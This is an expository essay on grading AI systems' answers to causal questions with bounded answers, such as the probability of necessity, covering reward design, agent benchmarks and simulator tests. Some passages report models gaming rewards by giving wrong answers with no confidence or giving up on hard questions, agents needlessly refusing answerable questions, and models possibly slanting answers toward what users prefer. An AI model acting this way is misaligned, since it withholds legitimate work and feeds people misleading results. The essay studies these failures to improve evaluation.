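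Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, tested a reward similar to checking whether an answer falls within the bounds. Their models predicted how long disruptions on New York's public transport would last. They compared an all-or-nothing reward, which gave full credit to any prediction within a fixed distance of the true duration and none to the rest, with a graded reward, which gave more credit the closer a prediction came. The share of predictions within five minutes of the truth was 10.6% lower, in relative terms, with the all-or-nothing reward than with the graded one. In several runs with the all-or-nothing reward, accuracy also fell near the end of training.

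Fang and colleagues could reward closeness because they knew the true duration. For PN, rewarding closeness to the midpoint would favour an arbitrary number. A safer design keeps the reward flat inside the interval and lowers it gradually outside, so that training can still move a model toward the interval when all its attempts miss. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) offers a way to interpret such a reward as the chance of passing a test with a random tolerance. If the tolerance is exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.05, an answer of 0.34 for PN would score 0.88 and an answer of 0.40 would score 0.26.

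The Brier comparison supports this order for answers on the same side of the interval. It doesn't support ranking 0.34 above 0.20. Although 0.20 is further from the interval, the two answers are on opposite sides of it, so the true PN could be closer to either. The graded reward is therefore a training aid, and the examiner should go back to pass-or-fail scoring when she tests the finished model.

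#### Rewarding honest confidence

An all-or-nothing reward also encourages guessing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a confident correct answer, and treats an abstention the same as a mistake. They asked models to state their confidence with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty on that confidence from the usual reward for correctness. They proved that a model maximises this reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is. On questions with some of the supporting text removed, their model's average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be right. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%.

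The score must include the point for being right. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy on easy mathematics questions was 0.03%, compared with 95.4% for a model trained only on correctness. Training on the log loss, another standard penalty, gave 0.01%. The models had learned to be well calibrated by giving wrong answers with no confidence. Such answers lose nothing, whereas a system that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence loses 0.0475 points per question on average.

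Too large a penalty can do similar damage. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns an average of 2p² − p points on a question it has probability p of getting right. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by giving up on those questions. Training with this reward gave 9.6% accuracy on the hardest questions in a set with some sources removed, compared with 21.0% for training on correctness alone. With the single penalty that Damani and colleagues use, the average is p², which is never negative, and accuracy on the same questions was 20.3%.

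These rewards can be combined with a membership test, because a program can check whether an answer lies inside the interval. But the model would then learn to state its chance of passing the test rather than the chance that its number is true. A model that can compute the bounds would be right to answer "0.30, with 100% confidence" if 0.30 lies inside them. A patient who read that would think the data showed PN to be exactly 0.30.

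#### Rewarding ranges and witnesses

Some training methods accept a range as the label. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, train a model to put as much total probability as possible on the numbers inside a range. They designed the method for measurements whose true value is hidden by rounding or a detection limit. In a test where only a tenth of the training labels were meant to be exact, the error in the model's predicted distribution was 0.0070, compared with 0.0159 when they discarded the inexact labels and 0.0292 when they replaced each range with one representative number. This is a reason not to train on midpoints, because a model learns to reproduce the filled-in numbers.

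Their method would also have almost no effect on which value a model chooses inside the interval for PN. Language models write numbers digit by digit, and Yan and colleagues prove that a digit gets no direct training signal if every way of completing the number stays inside the range. With three decimals, the method would train the first digit, the second after 0.2 or 0.3, and the third only after 0.22 or 0.33, where the limits fall. Measurements of the same thing with overlapping ranges can reveal more about where the true values lie, but repeating a question about PN can't, because the same data always give the same interval.

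Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reward a model for listing several different valid answers. In a medical test, their model found more of the plausible diagnoses than one trained to give a single answer, but its first suggestion was correct less often (42% vs. 50%). For PN, the same reward would give full marks to 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302, which differ but show almost nothing about the range. Rewarding the distance between the lowest and highest answers, and giving nothing if any answer falls outside the bounds, would push the model towards the endpoints.

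An examiner can also reward ranges directly. For answers that mark out a region, *What Broke & Why* recommends dividing the overlap between the answer and the correct region by the total area they cover. By this measure, "0.20 to 0.40" scores 0.56 for PN and "0 to 1" scores 0.11. The measure treats ranges that are too wide and too narrow alike. A range half the correct width that lies inside the correct interval scores 0.5, and so does a range twice the correct width that contains it, but only the narrower range excludes possible values. An examiner who cares about this difference could deduct more for leaving out possible values.

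A witness would be harder to produce by guessing, and a program can check it just as easily. Partial credit for each equation that a witness satisfies could help a model improve step by step, but most of the credit should depend on matching the trial rates as well as the observational study. *What Broke & Why* warns that a model can earn credit for intermediate steps without getting any closer to a correct answer. That would happen here with credit for matching the observational study alone, because a population can match all four of its cells with any PN from 0 to 1.

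## How language models and simulators have fared against bounds

Researchers have run several tests of existing systems that are relevant to grading by bounds. They have asked a language model for PN, given AI agents data that were insufficient to answer the question, and compared a medical simulator with real patients' records.

### Asking a language model for PN

Rovai (2026), in *WorldKernel*, asked Anthropic's Claude about a trial in which 70% of treated people and 50% of untreated people recover, the same rates as in the invented trial. These rates put PN between 0.286 and 0.714 for a patient who was assigned to treatment and recovered. Claude had the full tables of results and answered 0.40 all five times.

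That answer is possible, so a membership reward would give it full marks. It would be correct if 42% of people recovered either way, the treatment helped 28% and harmed 8%, and the other 22% never recovered. Rovai describes two other populations with the same recovery rates. PN is 0.286 in the one where the treatment harms nobody, and 0.500 in the one where people's outcomes with and without treatment are independent.

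Rovai calls 0.40 the estimate that follows from independence, but the paper's own figure for that estimate is 0.500. The model may instead have confused PN with PS, which is 0.2/0.5 = 0.40 at these rates if the treatment harms nobody. In that case, its answer fell inside the PN interval by luck. If 40% recovered with the treatment and 20% without it, the same mistake would give 0.25, which is below PN's lower bound of 0.50.

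A larger test used 300 random causal models, each with a known PN. The language model's answers were off by 0.23 on average, and 28% of them were impossible, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Rovai compared these answers with a formula that assumes independence and so always answers with the share of untreated people who stay ill. The formula was off by 0.18 on average and never gave an impossible answer. A membership test would therefore rank the formula above the language model, although nothing in the data supports the independence assumption.

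The 28% is more informative than the average errors, because an impossible answer is wrong whatever the true PN is, while the average errors depend on how Rovai drew the random models. If treatments in those models had rarely harmed anyone, PN would have been near the lower limit and the independence formula would have done much worse.

A model might give an impossible answer because it reports the average effect instead of PN or because it makes an arithmetic mistake, and the answer alone does not show the cause. If a treatment helps on average and some treated people stay ill, the average effect is always below the lower bound on PN, which is the average effect divided by the recovery rate among the treated. Rovai states that the model succeeds on questions the data do settle, but gives no score for them. That score would help separate arithmetic mistakes from a misunderstanding of PN.

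Another question asked for a *natural direct effect*. Suppose a drug affects recovery partly by changing inflammation. Its natural direct effect is the change in the recovery rate if everyone took the drug but kept the inflammation they would have had without it. In Rovai's example, even a complete set of experiments can only place this effect between −0.381 and 0.187. The language model answered −0.09 every time. That answer passes because it lies within the bounds, but it suggests that the direct effect is harmful when the data also allow it to be beneficial. The independence formula got the sign wrong in 27% of 300 random models of this kind. Rovai did not test the language model on these 300 models.

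Rovai goes too far in concluding that prediction cannot represent uncertainty about how a person's outcomes with and without treatment are related. No one can learn that relationship from the data, but anyone who can do the arithmetic can still report the interval. The tests show that one model gave single numbers, but not what it would have done if asked for limits. The paper has one author, does not print the prompt and calls the model "Claude" without giving a version. The 28% figure is an early warning, and it does not establish the error rate of current systems.

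Much of the paper is about computing bounds when the exact linear program is too large. With 40 treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, that program has about 1.1 trillion unknowns. Rovai's approximation keeps only the 40 recovery rates and the 780 overlaps between pairs of treatments. The resulting range always includes every possible answer, but it can also include impossible ones. With three treatments, the approximate range for how many people would recover under all three was too wide in 24% of random examples.

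### Agents that should sometimes decline to answer

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested twelve AI agents on invented data. For each question, a program samples a hidden causal model and generates a table of data from it, and a language model turns the causal diagram into a story. The agent receives the story and usually the data, can write and run code, and has to work out the diagram itself. The hidden model is used to grade the agent, since it determines both the true answer and whether unlimited data could reveal that answer. When unlimited data could not, the agent scores only by abstaining.

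In one of the stories, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating their fields, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the subsoil affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much soil they lose, but nobody has recorded it. The subsidy is an instrument, like the letter recommending the invented drug, and it does not identify the average effect of irrigation on erosion.

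All the agents took two exams three times each. A "realistic" exam of 100 questions imitates the mix of problems in published research, and a hard exam of 200 questions has noisier measurements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the realistic exam, with correct responses to 96% of the questions that had a discrete answer, such as yes or no, including those that called for an abstention. It also had the best pass rate on the hard exam (90%), but finished fourth overall because its intervals for numerical effects were poor. GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, came first.

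The agents had almost no trouble reading the stories. When a question asked for the causal diagram, they recovered it perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. They had much more trouble deciding whether the diagram allowed an answer. The table shows results on the discrete questions of the realistic exam for four agents, none of which ever abstained when there was an answer to give:

| Agent | Correct when there was an answer | Abstained when there was none |
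|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82% | 52% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 46% |

The last column is based on 16 questions, or 48 attempts per agent, so small differences mean little, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the others is too large to dismiss. Several other agents also answered nearly all the identifiable questions correctly and abstained on only about half of the rest.

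The models' most common reasoning error was to claim that the data determined an effect when the data did not. They usually made this claim because the story contained an instrument. A model would make this error if it took the 30-point effect in the letter example as the effect on everyone.

The wording of the question also mattered. On the realistic exam, Claude Opus 4.8 abstained correctly on 87% of questions about whether or how an effect could be determined. It abstained on only 11% of questions that requested an estimate of an effect the data could not determine. These percentages come from only a handful of questions, but they fit the concern that a system may apply a rule correctly when asked about it, yet ignore it when asked for a number.

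On the hard exam, some agents declined to answer identifiable questions. GPT-5.5 did this more often than it answered unidentifiable ones. Leban and colleagues count both as failures. An examiner who rewarded abstention on unidentifiable questions without penalising it on identifiable ones would miss the needless abstentions.

They also asked three of the agents 45 questions, ten times each. GPT-6 Astra's success on the discrete questions barely changed from one attempt to the next. GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B usually got a discrete question right at least once in five attempts, but were much less likely to get it right all five times. A grader who asks only once will therefore overrate some systems. Asking again doesn't help when a system repeats the same mistake, as the five identical answers of 0.40 show.

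Some questions asked the agents for a 95% interval for an effect that the data determine. Fewer than 95% of these intervals contained the true effect. Three-quarters of those that missed were centered close to the true effect but were too narrow. The agents were overconfident about sampling and measurement error, but no question asked for an identified interval, so the result doesn't show whether they could work one out.

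#### What abstention leaves out

Suppose one of the stories were about the invented drug and the letter, with no trial. The average effect would not be identified, so abstaining would score 1 and any other response would score 0. The answer "between 0.06 and 0.66" would score 0, even though it is the most the data can show and establishes that the drug does more good than harm. An answer of 0.90, which is impossible, would also score 0.

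Asking for bounds instead would not always work. In 59 of the 100 realistic questions, the outcome is on a continuous scale, such as tons of soil per hectare. Unless such an outcome has a known minimum and maximum, the data may place no limit on the average effect, and then an agent can do no better than abstain. The average effect on a yes-or-no outcome always has limits, so the grader could give full marks for the range, some for an abstention and none for a number outside it.

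CausalDS also has no questions about PN, PS or PNS. Its counterfactual questions are about averages, such as the effect on people who took the treatment. It can measure accuracy well because Leban and colleagues built the hidden models and know every true effect, which nobody knows for real patients.

### Testing a simulator against patient records

A *digital twin* is a simulator that predicts how a real thing, such as an aircraft or a patient, would respond to different actions. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared its predictions with the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

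Testing a simulator by comparing its results for a treatment with those of real patients who received it can mislead, because doctors may have chosen the treatment for reasons missing from the records. Taufiq (2024) explains in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that most methods for judging a new treatment policy from old records assume no such reasons are missing. Cornish and colleagues wanted a test that would be valid even if some were.

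They show that such a test can refute a simulator but cannot certify it. If some patients did not receive a treatment, even unlimited records cannot determine how they would have responded to it. If the records could prove a simulator right, anyone could run it to find out how the whole population would respond, which the records cannot determine. Certifying a simulator therefore requires either data from a randomized trial or a further assumption, such as that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices.

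A prediction outside the worst-case bounds is enough to refute a simulator. The observational study of the invented drug puts the recovery rate if everyone took it between 45% and 95%. A simulator that predicted 97% would therefore be wrong, but a prediction of 90% would pass even though the trial rate is 70%.

#### Bounds for a course of treatment

The width of worst-case bounds, as a fraction of the outcome's full range, equals the share of people who did not receive the treatment. For the invented drug, that share is one half. The bounds are much wider in intensive care, because doctors adjust treatment from hour to hour. The study covered four hours, and each hour had 25 possible combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). That makes 390,625 possible courses of treatment, and few patients received any particular one.

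Cornish and colleagues narrowed the bounds by using what happened during treatment. Suppose a plan calls for fluids in each of the first two hours. Of 1,000 patients, 900 receive fluids in the first hour, and half of those 900 then have low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids again to 360 of the 450 with low blood pressure, but to only 90 of the other 450, so 450 patients follow the whole plan. The remaining 550 could have had any outcome under it, so the bounds on the average outcome span 55% of its possible range.

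The researchers can instead ask about patients who would have low blood pressure after an hour of fluids. But 100 patients received no fluids in the first hour, and nobody knows which of them belong to this group. The researchers can therefore keep every patient who fits the description for as long as she follows the plan, which includes all 100 plus the 450 who had low blood pressure. Of these 550 patients, 360 followed the whole plan, so the bounds span only about 35% of the range.

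Keeping some patients who do not belong is safe because it can only widen the bounds. All of these patients left the plan, so the calculation gives them the lowest possible result for the lower bound and the highest possible result for the upper bound. Cornish and colleagues also prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions.

#### What the records refuted

They set aside 5% of the patients and used them to choose 721 combinations of a measurement, a time, a course of treatment and a type of patient. For each combination they tested two hypotheses, that the simulator's average was not too low and that it was not too high, for a total of 1,442. Their margins of error are valid for samples of any size, and they limited the chance of any false rejection across all the tests to 5%.

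The records refuted 85 of the hypotheses. Pulse consistently gave too little chloride in the blood and too low a skin temperature, and too much sodium and glucose. Chloride alone accounted for 24 rejections in 94 tests. Simpler worst-case bounds, which ignore what happened during treatment, produced only 22 rejections in 690 tests. A less cautious way of calculating the margins of error raised the 85 to 281. (The text counts ten quantities with a rejection, but the table of results has nine. Only the simpler bounds produced a rejection for the tenth, the pressure of oxygen in the arteries.)

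Pulse accepts seven facts about a patient at the start, including age, heart rate and blood pressure, and sets everything else to a default value. Of the 85 rejections, 83 are for quantities that start at a default. The simulator is still wrong about these patients, but much of the error may come from these starting values rather than from how it models their response to treatment.

Comparing the simulator directly with treated patients could mislead in both directions. In one group, its average for blood bicarbonate was close to that of real patients who had the same treatment, yet the records refuted it. In another group, the two averages were further apart, but the simulator might still have been right. When most patients in a group follow a plan, the bounds are narrow, so even a small gap can refute a prediction.

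None of the 162 heart rate tests produced a rejection. This is weak evidence in the simulator's favour, because the bounds may have been too wide, or the patients too few, to expose an error. The method is best at finding particular predictions that should not be trusted. Cornish and colleagues also warn that their results may mislead if patients' responses change after the test, and they call their way of choosing patient groups ad hoc.

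### Predicting the effect of a new model

Hospitals use AI models to warn doctors about patients who may soon become seriously ill. A randomized trial can show whether a model saves lives, but its developers may replace it soon afterwards, and running a new trial for every version would be slow and expensive. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) use a trial of earlier versions to calculate bounds on how patients would fare with an untested one.

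A new version may raise alerts for patients who never triggered one in the trial, so the trial doesn't show how an alert would affect them. Doctors may also respond differently to the same alert if they trust the new version more. Chen and Oberst assume that an alert from a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome than the same alert from a worse-performing model. They also assume that when a model raises no alert, its performance doesn't affect the outcome. If no model in the trial made the same decision about a patient as the new version would, her outcome under the new version could be anything.

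Their simulation has four equally large groups of patients, whose chances of developing a disease are 90%, 70%, 60% and 50%. Two models and a control group with no alerts take part in the trial. The table treats the simulation's rates as exact, measures performance by accuracy at predicting the disease, and adds two updates that were not in the trial:

| Model | Raises alerts for groups at | Accuracy | Survival | Limits from the trial |
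|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial model 1 | 70% | 42.5% | 43.6% | observed |
| Trial model 2 | 60%, 50% | 37.5% | 56.9% | observed |
| Update A | 70%, 60%, 50% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| Update B | 90%, 70% | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

Trial model 1 raised alerts for the group at 70% risk, and about 94% of those patients survived. Update A would raise the same alerts and is more accurate, so at least that share should survive with it. Trial model 2 provides lower limits for the next two groups in the same way. Update A raises no alerts for the group at 90% risk, so their survival stays at the 30% seen without alerts. Averaging over the four groups gives a lower limit of 70.4% for overall survival with Update A.

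Update B has wider limits because it raises alerts for the group at 90% risk, which no trial model did. Even so, its upper limit is below update A's lower limit, so the trial shows that A would save more patients, although it tested neither update and B is more accurate. In the simulation, doctors already watch the highest-risk patients, so an alert does little for those patients. If the assumptions hold, the trial would refute a promise of 70% survival from B's developers.

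The trial can also refute the assumptions. If it includes two models of different accuracy, researchers can look at patients for whom both gave the same output. If these patients do worse with the more accurate model, by more than chance can explain, the assumption about performance is false. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several models in a trial.

That assumption is hard to believe when a model is wrong, since doctors who trust it are more likely to follow its mistakes. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) instead assume that better performance helps patients when a prediction is correct and hurts them when it is not. They measure performance separately for different types of patient. They also assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.

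Suppose every model in the trial missed a patient's pneumonia, and the new version would have caught it. Chen and Oberst's bounds allow any outcome for her, because no model in the trial gave that diagnosis. Under the newer assumptions, she would do at least as well as she did in the trial. In a simulation built partly from real data, these assumptions gave more informative bounds.

The method works best when researchers know the correct diagnosis for everyone in the trial, which may be expensive to establish. The assumption about correct predictions could also fail, for example if a false alarm brings a doctor to a patient who is seriously ill with something else. Zhang and colleagues provide tests for their assumptions too, but caution that passing them does not prove the assumptions hold. The tests compare averages, while the assumptions are about every patient, and a future model could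 violate an assumption that held for all the models in the trial.

Both papers use simulations to demonstrate their bounds. A second trial would be a better test, since a trial can measure the survival rate with a new model, unlike PN. If the measured rate fell outside the bounds by more than chance could explain, and the patients were comparable, at least one of the assumptions would have to be false.

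## What a passing answer can still get wrong

PN is the share of choosers' recoveries that the invented drug caused. A grader who passes an answer between 0.222 and 0.333 for PN never learns whether it was true. She can still find some faults by checking the working behind the answer or comparing it with the system's other answers.

### A wrong formula that lands in the interval

Suppose a system calculates PN by dividing the trial's 20-point effect by the treated recovery rate. Its answer, 0.2/0.7 = 0.286, passes because it lies inside the interval. But this is the excess-risk ratio, which Tian and Pearl show equals PN only if choosers and decliners would respond alike (exogeneity) and the drug harms nobody (monotonicity). Exogeneity fails here, because 90% of choosers recovered with the drug, compared with 70% of people in the trial. If monotonicity still holds, PN is 0.222.

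Epidemiologists often call the excess-risk ratio the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl consider that a misnomer because the ratio is purely statistical without causal assumptions, which people who use it rarely state.

A grader can't tell from the number alone where it came from. The lower limit on PS happens to be 200/700, which is also 0.286, so a system that confused PN with PS might give the same answer. She can learn more by changing the data and asking again. The table keeps the trial and the choosers as they were and changes only how many of the 1,000 decliners recovered:

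| Decliners who recovered | Limits on PN | Excess-risk ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.111 to 0.222 | 0.286 | Fails |
| 300 | 0.222 to 0.333 | 0.286 | Passes |
| 400 | 0.333 to 0.444 | 0.286 | Fails |

The ratio stays the same because it uses only the trial data. Other wrong formulas will pass on other data, so an examiner should list the mistakes she expects and choose data sets on which each gives an impossible answer. A mistake she hasn't thought of may still pass.

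AI models fairly often make reasoning errors even when they answer hard physics questions correctly. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions to such questions from three leading models. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained an error in the reasoning. That figure is rough because reviewers often disagreed about errors, and the lead author settled 16 of the 24 cases.

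Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight AI models to look for the errors. Telling these checkers the correct final answer raised the share of errors they caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's own answer was wrong. When the solution's answer was right but its working was faulty, there was no sign of improvement (−8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to 3). In a further test, the researchers gave seven of the checkers a solution's wrong answer as the known correct one, and the share of faulty solutions they flagged fell by 66 points.

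A checker who knows that 0.286 is inside the interval might be reassured just as easily, so it seems safer to have the checker judge the working before seeing the interval. An examiner can also ask the system to write its method as a short program and run it on all three data sets in the table. Asking for a witness model wouldn't expose the mistake, because a system could use the wrong formula and then look for a population that gives 0.286.

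### Answers that cannot all be true

Suppose a system answers 0.222 for PN, 0.286 for PS and 0.40 for PNS, the share of the whole population that the drug helps. Each answer is an endpoint of its interval, so all three pass. But the first two imply that PNS is 0.45 × 0.222 + 0.35 × 0.286 = 0.20 and that the drug harms nobody, while a PNS of 0.40 implies that it harms 400 of the 2,000 people. The gap of 0.20 between the two PNS values is too large to be a rounding error, since rounding to three decimals could explain about 0.001 at most.

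A grader who marks each answer separately would give this system full marks, but checking the identity that links the three quantities exposes the contradiction.

Even PN and PS can conflict once the bounds use the trial results by severity. PN can still be as high as 0.333 and PS as high as 0.571, but together those values would make PNS 0.35, and the results by severity limit it to 0.30. If PN is 0.333, PS can be at most 0.429. A grader who asks only about PN and PS, and checks each against its own sharp interval, will pass 0.333 and 0.571 together, even though no population can produce both.

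In *The Missing Corner*, Qi and Xiong (2026) study this problem for average effects. In their simplest example, the data allow several pairs of recovery rates, from 0.3 without treatment and 0.5 with it up to 0.5 without and 0.7 with. The two rates rise together, so the effect is always 0.2. Taken separately, the untreated rate is between 0.3 and 0.5 and the treated rate is between 0.5 and 0.7, so someone who subtracts one interval from the other will conclude that the effect could be anything from 0 to 0.4. The missing corner is the combination of an untreated rate of 0.3 and a treated rate of 0.7. Each rate is possible on its own, but the data rule out the two together.

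Qi and Xiong's main theorem concerns data from several places, such as hospitals, whose patients have the same mix of response types but whose doctors choose treatments differently. The analyst assumes upper and lower limits on the probability of treatment for patients of each response type. They prove that subtracting the two intervals gives sharp bounds on the average effect for every possible data set if and only if those limits are the same in all the hospitals.

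That condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose one hospital treats a quarter of its patients and another treats three-quarters. The analyst applies the same rule to both: no response type's odds of treatment can be more than double, or less than half, the hospital's overall odds. This allows treatment probabilities from 14% to 40% in the first hospital and from 60% to 86% in the second. For one such data set, subtraction puts the largest possible effect at 0.049, but the true maximum is 0.008. An effect of 0.049 is impossible because the share of patients who would recover with or without treatment would have to be at least 57% to fit one hospital's records and at most 41% to fit the other's.

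The loss can hide the direction of an effect. Qi and Xiong construct two data sets for which subtraction gives the same upper limit, 0.023. The true upper limits are −0.006 and 0.006, so the treatment in the first data set must do harm on average, which subtraction fails to show. In samples, though, the tighter limits had no visible benefit. Across 3,600 simulated studies with up to 30,000 people in each place, neither method ever classified an effect as negative, even when it was. The problem therefore matters most for exam questions that state the rates as exact.

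To catch answers that each fall within their bounds but can't all be true together, a grader can put all of a system's answers into a single linear program and check whether any population fits them. She can also ask the system for one witness model that yields every answer. No such model exists for the answers 0.222, 0.286 and 0.40.

Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, score consistency separately from accuracy. They asked models about a party where each child's happiness depends on candy and on whether certain other children are happy, then calculated the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) from the replies. In this puzzle, the PNS for a whole chain of influence equals the product of the PNS values along its links. When OpenAI's GPT-4o saw worked examples first, the products of its estimates for parts of the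 chain were within 10% of the truth more than 95% of the time, but its direct estimate for the whole chain was never that close. OpenAI's o1 got everything right. Both models are long out of date and this was a single puzzle, but the method is useful here because checking consistency doesn't require knowing the true PNS.

### Two passing answers, two verdicts

The outcome in the invented trial could be an illness instead of a recovery. If it strikes 70% of people assigned to an exposure and 50% of the others, PN for an exposed person who fell ill is between 0.286 and 0.714. If she sues, she has to show that the exposure more probably than not caused her illness. She loses if an AI system tells the court that PN is 0.3 and wins if it says 0.7, but a membership reward gives both answers full marks.

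The language model Rovai tested answered 0.40 at these rates, so a court that relied on it would reject every such claim. But the data are equally compatible with a PN of 0.714, at which the claimant should win.

The examiner can ask for the verdict as well as the number, and accept "the data don't settle it" as a verdict. The correct verdict is that the claim is proved if the whole interval is above 0.5, refuted if the whole interval is below 0.5, and unsettled otherwise. A judge has to decide even an unsettled case, and would normally rule against a claimant who has the burden of proof. But that ruling means only that she has not proved her case, whereas an answer of 0.3 means that the exposure probably did not cause her illness.

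For people who chose the invented drug and recovered, every passing answer is below 0.5 and leads to the same verdict. A narrow interval doesn't guarantee this for other decisions. Suppose an insurer will pay for the drug only if it caused at least a quarter of those recoveries. Answers of 0.23 and 0.32 both pass, but the insurer would refuse to pay based on the first and agree based on the second. Before using a question, an examiner should find out what decision the answer is for and check whether the decision's threshold falls inside the interval.

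### Always leaning the same way

Suppose 1,000 people bring this claim, and a system that the defendant supplies answers 0.286 every time and passes every time. If the true PN is 0.714 for these claimants, the system's average error is 0.429, the full width of the interval. If damages were $100,000 multiplied by PN, the defendant would pay $28.6 million in total instead of $71.4 million.

Errors that all go the same way don't cancel over so many cases the way random errors partly would. Checking for coherence doesn't help either, because the lower limits on PN, PS and PNS for the invented drug all belong to one possible population, and so do the upper limits. A system can therefore report either set without contradicting itself. Maasch and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model doubles both the true PNS and the product it should equal, so its two answers are consistent but wrong.

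No score calculated from the data can penalise a slant toward one end of the interval, because the data give no basis for ranking two answers inside it. If developers train a model with one reward for answers inside the interval and another for pleasing users, the model could learn to give whichever end users prefer without losing any of the first reward.

A grader can look for a slant by recording where each answer falls in its interval, from 0 at the lower limit to 1 at the upper limit, and averaging these positions over many questions. An average near 0 is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove bias, because a system that openly assumes the treatment never prevents the outcome would also score 0.

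A better test uses the same figures in two stories. In one, a drug company wants credit for patients' recoveries, so a high PN favours it. In the other, the company is being sued over patients' illnesses, so a low PN favours it. If the system answers 0.7 in the first story and 0.3 in the second, both answers pass, but the data cannot explain the difference. There may still be a good reason for it. For example, it may be more plausible that a drug cures some people and harms others than that a poison protects anyone. The examiner can ask the system for its reason and judge it. If the system has none, she has found a bias, though she has not proved either answer wrong.

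### The group and the patient

A system can be exactly right about a group and still mislead every patient in it. In the trial of the invented drug, 700 of the 1,000 treated patients recovered. The results by severity show how many of these recoveries the drug could have caused:

| Severity | Recovered | Because of the drug | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 475 | 50 to 75 | 0.105 to 0.158 |
| Severe | 225 | 150 to 225 | 0.667 to 1 |
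| All | 700 | 200 to 300 | 0.286 to 0.429 |

An answer of 0.35 for all 700 passes and may be true. But it cannot be right for a patient whose severity is known, because PN is at most 0.16 if her case was mild and at least 0.67 if it was severe. A court that used 0.35 for everyone would find in each case that the drug probably did not cause the recovery, and it would be wrong about every severe case. An examiner can prevent this by stating in the question what is known about the patient.

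More detail narrows the group but usually doesn't identify the people the drug helped. Suppose we knew that PN was 30% for the 900 people who chose the drug and recovered. Then the drug helped 270 of them, but their records look the same as those of the other 630. A system that picked 270 names at random would be correct for 81 of them on average. If it said the drug helped none of the 900, it would be correct for 70% of them but miss everyone who was helped. Population figures determine the answer for an individual only when PN is 0 or 1, as in the imaginary lawsuit over Mr. A's death.

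### When nothing can fail

All these faults are worst when the bounds are vacuous, because a system can then tell each audience what they want to hear and always pass.

Examiners can tell in advance when this will happen. Tian and Pearl list what can be learned about PN from a trial, an observational study or both, with and without exogeneity and monotonicity. Four of the twelve combinations allow PN to be anywhere from 0 to 1. All four use only one kind of study and do not assume exogeneity.

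When the data leave a wide range, it is tempting to ask several AI models and trust the answer that most of them give.

### What agreement can add

Suppose several models label every text in a set as toxic or not toxic, and nobody knows which labels are right. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that the labels alone leave the true share of toxic texts anywhere from 0 to 100%, however many models there are and however well they agree. If all the models label the same 60% of texts toxic, those texts could all be toxic, or the models could all be making the same mistake.

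Assuming that toxic texts get at least as many "toxic" labels on average as harmless ones doesn't help. The averages could still be equal, in which case the labels may have nothing to do with the truth.

Outside evidence of the models' accuracy does help. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 texts that experts had already labelled, 65% of them as toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of all the texts, including 79.5% of the toxic ones and 12.9% of the harmless ones. Since it flagged at least 79.5% of the toxic texts, the toxic share is at most 0.562/0.795 = 70.7%. The lower limit is (0.562 − 0.129)/0.871 = 49.7%, which would be the toxic share if GPT-4 had flagged every toxic text and 12.9% of the harmless ones. Allowing for sampling error in the accuracy figures widens the range to 46.8–74.4%.

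Two other models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, labelled the same texts, but their labels did not narrow the range. Researchers who recorded only how many models labelled each text "toxic", and not which ones, would get a wider range, from 34.8% to 73.1%.

PN is harder to grade than toxicity because no expert can label an outcome that nobody has seen. Examiners could measure the models' accuracy on invented populations, but the results would depend on which populations they invented.

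Models given only the data for the invented drug will give the same answers whichever of the possible populations is real, so their answers can't help anyone work out which one it is. For a real drug, a model's training might have included useful information, such as how the drug works in the body. That would be new evidence, and the examiner should ask the model to state it so that she can check it.

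Even where there is a true answer to find, models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models that judge which of two replies is better. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, together they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

judges whose errors are unrelated. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, that is about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so they counted as about 1.4 judges. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

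Numerical estimates show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that thirty rough estimates of an unknown quantity from different models are about as informative as 1.65 independent ones, because the models err on the same questions and in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three companies' models on forecasts of 568 events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

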